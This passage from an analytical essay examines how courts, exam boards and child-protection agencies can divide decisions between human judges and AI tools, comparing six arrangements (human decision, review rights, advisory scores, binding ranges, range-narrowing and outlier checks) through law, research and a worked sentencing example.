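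LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, asks *for whom* a system is aligned. A system may do exactly what the company that built it wants and still badly serve the people it affects. In predictive policing, for example, the communities most affected have the least opportunity to correct the system. Defendants are in a similar position when a court scores them with COMPAS, whose formula is secret.

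Developers' value choices can go unnoticed unless the results look absurd. Susienka describes how Google gave its Gemini image generator, launched in February 2024, hidden instructions to make its pictures of people more diverse. Users noticed when they asked for German soldiers in 1943 uniforms and got a racially diverse group. If a developer slightly reduced the weight that a sentencing system gave to youth, some young men would spend a few more months in prison, but nobody would see anything as strange as those pictures.

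One remedy is to give the public a say in how values are weighted, but this takes more than collecting opinions. Steingrüber and Baum point out that training a model on thousands of people's judgments is a way to put values into a machine and does not determine whose values should go in. A company that hires the raters and writes the questions still holds the authority, however many people it asks.

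A real vote would do better, but it would not close the justificatory gap completely. Its rules, such as giving everyone an equal vote, rest on values that somebody might reject, so they need their own justification. People may also agree on too little. A citizens' assembly might conclude only that youth and public safety both matter, which would give the judge roughly as much guidance as the Sentencing Act gives her now. If engineers then turned that conclusion into precise weights, they would again be making the choice that people were supposed to make by voting.

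Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining experts and the public. Experts could list the considerations that bear on a sentence, for instance, and the public could decide how much each should count. This could give a sentencing rule or a marking scheme authority, because people can debate it before it applies to anyone. It would help less in the girl's case, because voters who have never heard of her aunt cannot say how much living with her aunt matters.

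### What people accept

Most research on public attitudes finds some resistance to machines making decisions like these. In nine studies published as *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people objected to machines making such decisions in law, medicine, driving and war, even when the outcome was good. They objected less when the machine only advised a person. Min Kyung Lee (2018) found that people considered an algorithm as fair as a human manager at scheduling work but less fair at evaluating work, a task closer to marking an essay.

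Resistance to AI judges depends partly on the procedure. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Minhao Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that people considered human judges fairer than AI judges. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision people could interpret.

People may also react to a machine differently when they think about who designed it. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, asked 1,002 American adults about a runaway mine train. Participants did not apply significantly different moral standards to a repairman and a repair robot. But when the description mentioned that company engineers had programmed the robot, or asked about the engineers themselves, participants reasoned much more in terms of moral rules and less in terms of outcomes. The scenario is very different from a court case, but the result suggests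 that people might answer a survey about "an AI judge" differently if the survey mentioned the company that built the AI.

None of these studies can show that a machine is entitled to decide. People may accept a system because they do not know what weights it uses, or because its mistakes harm other people. They may even be too forgiving of machines. Bigman and colleagues (2022) found that discrimination by an algorithm caused less moral outrage than discrimination by a person, so a biased court system might face fewer protests after automation.

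Public rejection does not prove that a decision-maker lacks authority. Courts sometimes have to acquit people whom most of the public would like to see in prison, and a burglar has to serve his sentence even if he rejects the court's right to judge him. Acceptance still matters in practice, because people are more likely to obey a court they consider fair. But legitimacy depends on whether people have good reason to accept a decision as binding, and some will refuse however good the reason is.

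## How laws and institutions can divide the decision

Legislatures, courts and exam boards have devised several ways to share decisions between people and machines, and most fit one of six arrangements. These differ in who settles a value conflict, who answers for the result and how much noise remains.

To compare them, suppose a court has ten judges and assigns cases to them at random. The law allows either prison or a community order for the 22-year-old burglar. Four of the judges would choose the community order because he has just found steady work. The other six would choose prison, for 12, 15, 18, 18, 21 and 36 months. If two men with identical cases come before this court, the chance that one goes to prison and the other doesn't is

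$$2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.48.$$

The prison terms average 20 months, with a standard deviation of about 7.7. The variation in terms and the split over prison are both noise, but a court might care about them for different reasons. The 36-month sentence looks like a mistake, while the split may be a reasonable disagreement about a hard case.

### A person must decide

The European Union comes close to reserving court decisions for people. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) classifies a system as "high-risk" if its maker intends it for a use listed in Annex III, such as helping a judge interpret the facts or apply the law, or evaluating what students have learned. High-risk systems are legal, but their makers and users must meet extra requirements, including human oversight.

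The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of that requirement, obliges makers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The article does not require a person to decide each case. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a public square, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. There is no such rule for exams marked or sentences proposed by AI.

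The principle that a judge must decide court cases appears in recital 61 of the Act's preamble: "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create a duty by itself. National constitutions and the right to a fair trial probably do more to prevent a machine from passing sentence in Europe.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a maker cannot escape the high-risk rules just by adding a human reviewer. The rules cover software that drafts judgments or suggests outcomes from similar past cases. They don't cover software that assigns cases to judges by workload or specialism, because the Commission regards that as administration, even though the assignment may matter more to the burglar than anything else the court's software does.

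Annex III does not mention child protection. The closest entry covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, such as social housing or childcare. A parent reported for neglect has not applied for a service, so a tool that scores such reports, like Allegheny's, probably falls outside that entry. Software that matches a child with a foster home is harder to classify.

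Under the draft guidelines, social services may be acting on a court's behalf when it appoints them to write a report on a family, and the rules for court systems could then apply to software they use for the report. The same program might therefore be high-risk when a caseworker uses it for a court-ordered report but not when she uses it to decide whether to visit a family. The guidelines are still a draft, but the list in Annex III is exhaustive, so the Commission would have to amend it formally to cover child protection in general.

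None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply, unless the design changes significantly, in which case the duties apply sooner. A court that installs a sentencing tool next year could therefore use it for more than two years before the high-risk rules apply.

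India's proposed rules for courts are stricter. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026), a draft published for comment in June, would keep AI "strictly subservient to human judgment" and give judicial officers sole authority over law, fact and justice. A judge could not excuse a plainly wrong decision by blaming an opaque system or an AI's invented facts. Bar and Bench's *Lawyers can use AI if...Supreme Court releases draft regulations* reports that the draft bars AI from deciding cases or predicting bail outcomes. *Fifty-Seven Million Cases*, by the blogger rawveg (2026), says the ban also covers scores for the risk of reoffending. If so, Indian courts could not use the kind of tool that judges use in Virginia and Wisconsin.

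However, the Indian draft lets an officer skip checking an AI's output if she records her reasons. She would still be accountable, but this exception seems to weaken the promise that a person really decides. The draft also includes a presumption in favour of responsible AI adoption, so courts would be under some pressure to use the technology while limiting its role.

UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, published non-binding guidelines for AI in courts in December 2025, containing 15 principles. In its 2024 survey, 44% of judges and other court professionals had used AI tools, but only 9% had received training or information about them, according to HackerNoon. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges, goes further than most regulators by arguing that the right to an independent tribunal requires access to a human judge.

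In the United States, how judges divide decisions with AI depends largely on how they understand their own role. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) quotes an appeals court's comment on a trial judge who had told a newspaper that he used AI in some of his work. Quoting a senator, the court warned that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment".

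A lawsuit in Nevada tested whether a judge who ignores that warning can be sued. T. Matthew Phillips, a party in a family case, sued Judge Mari Parlade, claiming that she had relied "wholly" on AI to rule against him. He argued that such a ruling was not a judicial act, so she should lose the immunity that protects judges from lawsuits over their decisions. A federal court dismissed his claim in August 2026. *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made* (Berman, 2026) explains that the court looked at the kind of act involved. Issuing a ruling in a pending case is a normal judicial function, so it counted as a judicial act. Phillips also claimed that Parlade had acted without any jurisdiction by delegating the decision, but he cited no authority for this.

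The court did not find that Parlade had used AI, and Berman points out that nothing in the decision supports the allegation. The court also did not hold that judges may delegate rulings to AI. A losing party can still appeal or complain to a disciplinary body. But if a judge did let AI decide a case, the losing party probably couldn't get compensation from the judge, and might never find out that AI had made the decision.

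Exam regulators can enforce a human-decision rule more easily, because exam boards have to show them how papers are marked. Ofqual's rule against using AI as the sole marker is enforced this way, and the Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the largest exam boards, applies a similar rule to teachers marking coursework. An examiner may still defeat the purpose of such a rule while following its wording, by accepting a machine's mark after only a glance.

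If a rule requires a judge to decide without a machine, nothing changes for the burglar. The judge settles the conflict between his new job and public protection, and answers for her choice by giving reasons that a higher court can review. Two identical burglars still have a 48% chance of getting different kinds of sentence, and prison terms still range from 12 to 36 months. Judges also have to decide every easy case, because the rule doesn't distinguish easy cases from hard ones.

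### A machine may decide, with a right to human review

An agency can instead let a machine decide and give people a right to have a human review the result. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

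A separate 2016 directive covers criminal courts. It also forbids purely automated decisions that harm someone, unless a law authorises them and provides at least a right to human intervention. So a national parliament in Europe could authorise a sentencing program without breaching this rule, though the program might still breach the right to a fair trial.

The protection depends heavily on the word "solely". When England's A-level formula lowered students' grades in 2020, Ofqual took the view that it had not made automated decisions, because teachers and exam board staff were involved. Teachers had ranked the students, but no teacher or examiner decided whether the student ranked fourth in her history class deserved an A or a B.

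In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid Article 22 in this way. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract.

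The ruling was about contracts, but its reasoning could apply to child protection. If caseworkers nearly always followed a risk score when deciding whether to remove a child, a court might treat the score as the decision even though a caseworker signed the form. Such a rule would be much less likely to apply to Virginia's judges, who followed fewer than half of their tool's recommendations for leniency.

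The United Kingdom has since loosened the version of Article 22 that it kept after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows automated decisions if the organisation tells people about them and lets them respond, contest the result and get a person to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what "meaningful" covers.

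The 2025 Act affects the three domains differently. Marking an anonymous essay usually requires no sensitive data, so the Act is not a serious obstacle to machine marking, although Ofqual's rule is. A decision about the girl whose mother has relapsed would almost certainly use the mother's medical history, so an agency that wanted a machine to make it would need her explicit consent or a specific legal basis. Few mothers are likely to consent.

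Texas already uses human review in this way for its state tests. A school district or a family can ask for a person to rescore an answer the engine has marked, and the state charges $50 if the score stays the same. The fee discourages pointless requests, but it also lets a family's money and confidence affect who gets a second look. Students just below a score boundary have the most reason to ask, while a student whose original essay was underrated by two points may never suspect the error.

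A right to review therefore sends a case to a person when someone complains, whether or not the case is hard. The burglar may have a very hard case and not know that another sentence was possible. Another man may challenge a plainly correct sentence because he has nothing to lose.

Suppose the burglar's court uses a machine that gives everyone in his position 18 months in prison, and half of them ask a judge to decide afresh. The judges imprison 60% of those who ask, so 80% of all the burglars go to prison. The chance that two identical burglars get different kinds of sentence falls to

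$$2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32,$$

and the standard deviation of the prison terms falls to about 4.8 months. If every burglar asked, the figures would return to 48% and 7.7, and the machine would have saved the judges no work.

Whoever set the machine's weights has settled the conflict for the men who don't ask for a review. The court that adopted the machine has to answer for those men's sentences, and the reviewing judge answers for the rest. These figures also assume that the judges ignore the machine's 18 months, which is optimistic if they see it before opening the file.

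### A score may inform but not determine

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the case about COMPAS scores, the Wisconsin Supreme Court tried to give a machine some influence over sentencing without letting it decide. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, including fleeing from a police officer. COMPAS rated him high risk. The trial judge mentioned the rating when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

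Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because COMPAS's formula was a trade secret, so he could not check it. He also objected that the score described groups of people like him, when he was entitled to an individual sentence. Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges could use the scores.

Under the ruling, a judge may not use a COMPAS score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The judge may consider the score when deciding whether the person could be supervised safely in the community, but it can't be the determining factor. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports that contain scores must warn judges that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, that studies have raised concerns about minority offenders, and that nobody had yet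 validated the tool for Wisconsin's population.

These limits are hard to apply to the burglar. Whether he can live safely in the community is a large part of whether he should go to prison, so a judge who uses the score to answer the first question also uses it to answer the second. Suppose a score of 8 out of 10 leads her to choose prison instead of a community order. She can honestly list his earlier burglaries as an independent reason, even though they would not have led her to choose prison without the score.

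The trial judge said he would have given Loomis the same sentence without COMPAS. The scores affect sentencing only in cases where the judge would have given a different sentence without them, and in those cases the score made the difference, whatever else the judge wrote. A stricter reading of *Loomis* would allow the score only where it confirms what the judge had already decided, so courts would not need to buy the software.

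De Oliveira, whose argument about reasons is presented on Legal Theory Blog, proposes a different limit. His "Motivated Adjudication Continuity Standard" would permit an AI tool as long as reasoning written by a human judge remains the operative legal act. A court could not simply adopt a score as its judgment, but a judge could still make up her mind on seeing the score of 8 and write a good page of reasons afterwards.

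Giving every judge the same information does not necessarily make them agree. In the burglar's court, one of the four lenient judges might see a score of 8 and give him 18 months. Seven judges would then favour prison, and the chance of different outcomes for identical burglars would fall from 48% to 42%. But if the score were low, one of the six harsher judges might instead choose a community order, and the chance would rise from 48% to 50%.

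Under this arrangement, the judge still decides how to weigh the conflicting values and is accountable for that decision. But the company influenced her by choosing what to predict, and neither she nor the burglar can ask it to defend that choice in court.

### A public body fixes the weights in advance

The United States has tried to settle sentencing conflicts by rule on a large scale. In *Criminal Sentences* (1973), the federal judge Marvin Frankel complained that judges had almost unlimited power over sentences and used it in very different ways. He proposed a commission to write sentencing rules and suggested using computers to help judges think in a more orderly way. Congress created the U.S. Sentencing Commission in 1984, and its guidelines took effect in 1987.

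Under the guidelines, a judge adds up points for the offence, such as how much money the defendant took or whether he had a gun, to get an offence level from 1 to 43. The defendant's record puts him in one of six criminal history categories. A table converts the level and category into a range of months, such as 15 to 21. By law, the top of a range can exceed the bottom by no more than six months or 25%, whichever is greater.

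Until 2005, judges had to sentence within the range set by the table unless they could justify a departure. The table already contained the value judgments, and a machine could have done much of the arithmetic, but people still had to find the facts.

The Commission had not really ranked the purposes of punishment, however. It acknowledges in its guidelines manual that some people wanted sentences to reflect what offenders deserved and others wanted them to control crime. To get around the disagreement, the Commission started from the sentences judges had given in about 10,000 earlier cases. It turned those judges' mixture of priorities into a rule without having to say which priority was right, much as a program trained on their sentences would have done.

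In some areas the Commission did make its own choice. It thought courts had given probation too often for fraud, embezzlement and other economic crimes, so it made those sentences tougher. A few years earlier, Clancy and colleagues had found judges divided over this question. The Commission also instructed judges in the guidelines that a defendant's age was "not ordinarily relevant", which would have ruled out much of the burglar's case for leniency. It softened that policy in 2010, and in 2024 it recognised that youth could justify a lower sentence.

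The guidelines reduced noise. In *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (1999), James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith compared judges who received similar cases. Before the guidelines, the expected difference between two typical judges' average sentences was 4.9 months, or about 17%. From 1988 to 1993, it was 3.9 months, or about 11%. The improvement was modest, and the comparison covers only level noise, which is the variation in judges' average severity.

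In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the mandatory guidelines violated defendants' right to a jury trial, because judges were finding facts that required longer sentences. The Court therefore made the guidelines advisory. Two decisions in 2007 gave judges more discretion. *Gall v. United States* required appeal courts to defer to reasonable sentences outside the guideline range, and *Kimbrough v. United States* let judges depart from the guidelines if they disagreed with punishing crack cocaine offenses far more severely than powder cocaine offenses.

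Crystal Yang (2014) studied the results in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, using data on almost 400,000 defendants. Under the mandatory system, a relatively harsh judge gave a defendant about 2.8 months more than an average judge would have. After the later Supreme Court decisions, the difference roughly doubled. Judges evidently had different views all along, and the rule had kept them from acting on them.

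Some of the discretion judges gained in *Kimbrough* may have been worth the extra variation in sentences. Many judges thought the crack policy unjust, and Congress reduced the disparity between crack and powder cocaine sentences in 2010. A judge who departs from a bad rule makes sentences less equal but may make her own better. Rules also shift some discretion to prosecutors. The sentencing table gives two defendants the same range if they face the same charges, but a prosecutor can bring a lesser charge against one of them in return for a guilty plea.

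If the burglar's court had a binding prison range of 15 to 21 months, the four lenient judges would have to imprison him, presumably for the minimum. The others would keep their sentences or move them to the nearest end of the range. All identical burglars would then go to prison, and the standard deviation of their terms would be about 2.4 months. If the range were advisory and two of the lenient judges went back to community orders, the chance that two identical burglars would get different kinds of sentence would return to 32%.

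The commission settles the main value conflict here and must answer to the legislature for the range. The judge answers only for applying it. If the burglar persuades his judge that the commission never thought of someone like him, she can't do much, because a binding range would apply to hard and easy cases alike.

### A machine narrows the range

A machine can remove the options that nobody should choose and leave the rest to a person. Unlike a guideline, software works out a new range for each case. The pilot system in Sabah and Sarawak, for example, recommends a sentencing range based on similar cases. The European Commission's draft guidelines describe software for repetitive cases that finds similar decisions and suggests text for the judge. The Commission would class this software as high-risk because its combined output could influence the judgment, even if some of its parts only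 sort documents.

Such a system could find the 100 past cases most like the burglar's, discard the most lenient tenth and the harshest tenth, and show the judge the rest. She would then choose a sentence, knowing that similar offenders sent to prison usually get 12 to 24 months and that many others get community orders.

The range reproduces any errors in the cases it comes from. If courts have long punished burglars too severely, as many theorists of desert believe, the whole range will be too high. Software also derives this range from old files without the vote that a legislature must hold on a guideline range. If the system looks only at past prison sentences, it will not show a community order as an option, and its designers will have accidentally decided the hardest part of the case, which is whether to send the burglar to prison.

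The list is also likely to leave out new options. A community order with a place in a drug clinic that opened last month may be the best sentence for the burglar, but no past case includes that sentence. The court could let the judge add an option to the list and explain why.

This arrangement suits foster placement better than most decisions. Even at eleven at night, software can check which homes have a free bed, are licensed for a child of the girl's age and are within reach of her mother. If the aunt and the foster family four streets away both remain, the caseworker chooses between them. But a filter for distance could remove the aunt without the caseworker knowing, so the agency should let caseworkers see which homes the software rejected and why.

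In marking, software could show an examiner that 14 to 16 points would be normal for an essay and leave the final mark to her. But if the screen also shows the midpoint, 15, she may pick it without reading the essay closely.

With a binding range of 12 to 24 months and the community order still available, four judges would choose the community order and the other six would give 12, 15, 18, 18, 21 and 24 months. The standard deviation of the prison terms would fall from 7.7 months to about 3.9, because the range rules out the 36-month sentence. The chance of different kinds of sentence would still be 48%. The judge settles the conflict between values and is responsible for her choice, while the court is responsible for the limits that the software puts on her.

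### A machine checks for outliers

In the last arrangement, a person decides first, and software then compares her decision with those in similar cases. If hers is unusual, the software prompts her to reconsider. This order lets her form her own view before the software can influence it.

In a December 2022 opinion, China's Supreme People's Court told lower courts that AI must not replace judges' decisions, but it supported software that warns when a ruling deviates from similar ones. In the United States, the testing organisation ETS has used its e-rater engine as a similar check on human scoring in the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study. A person scored each essay, and the human score stood if the engine's was close. If the two were far apart, a second person scored the essay.

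A simple check measures how far a sentence $s$ is from the average $m$ for similar cases, in units of their standard deviation $d$:

$$z = \frac{s - m}{d}.$$

If similar burglars who went to prison got an average of 18 months, with a standard deviation of 6, the 36-month sentence has a $z$ of 3 and the 12-month sentence has a $z$ of −1. A court that checks every sentence with a $z$ above 2 or below −2 would check the first but not the second. It also wouldn't check a community order if the system's records showed that 40% of similar burglars got one.

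This kind of check cannot detect a mistake that most judges make. If every judge in the state gave burglars three years too many, no sentence would stand out. The check also cannot distinguish a careless sentence from a thoughtful one in an unusual case. The judge who gave 36 months may have read a victim's statement that the software did not take into account.

Much depends on what happens after a warning. The court could require the judge to give extra reasons, or ask a second judge to review the case. Sending the warning to her superiors would be riskier, because she might start choosing average sentences to avoid attention. Noise would fall, but judges would then be least willing to depart from the average in the unusual cases that call for it. If only she could see the warning, she would feel less pressure, but she could also ignore it.

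Checking many decisions together can reveal more than checking them one at a time. A 21-month sentence for one burglar is unremarkable, but a judge may not know that almost all of their sentences are above average. An exam board could likewise discover that an examiner gives original essays two marks fewer than her colleagues do, even though no single mark looks wrong.

If a warning that her sentence is unusual leads the judge who gave the burglar 36 months to reduce it to 24, the standard deviation falls to 3.9 months, as it does when software narrows the range. If she defends her sentence, the standard deviation stays at 7.7 months. The warning doesn't remove the split between prison and a community order, because neither choice is unusual. The judge settles the conflict and is accountable for the sentence, and the warning gives her a reason to explain it better.

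### The burglar under all six

| Arrangement | Who settles the value conflict | Who answers for the sentence | Chance that identical burglars get different kinds of sentence | Standard deviation of prison terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides | The judge | The judge | 48% | 7.7 months |
| A machine decides and half ask for review | Whoever set the weights, or the reviewing judge | The court that adopted the machine, or the reviewing judge | 32% | 4.8 months |
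| A high score informs the judge | The judge | The judge | 42% | 7.1 months |
| A public body sets a binding range | The public body | The public body for the range, the judge for the term | 0% | 2.4 months |
| A machine narrows the range | The judge | The judge, and the court for the limits | 48% | 3.9 months |
| A machine checks for outliers | The judge | The judge | 48% | 3.9 to 7.7 months |

The figures depend on invented judges, but the pattern would be much the same with others. A court can get rid of the 36-month sentence and still let the judge choose between prison and a community order. It can guarantee that identical burglars get the same kind of sentence only if somebody makes that choice for all of them beforehand, in a statute or in a machine's settings.

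Institutions can also combine these arrangements. Exam boards already have people mark to a fixed scheme and use hidden test answers to find examiners who stray from it. A legislature could set a minimum for violent burglaries, leave the choice open for a young man with a new job, and require courts to use software to flag any prison term above 30 months for review. In foster care, an agency could use software to search for available homes but require a caseworker who has met the girl to choose one and explain the choice to her mother.
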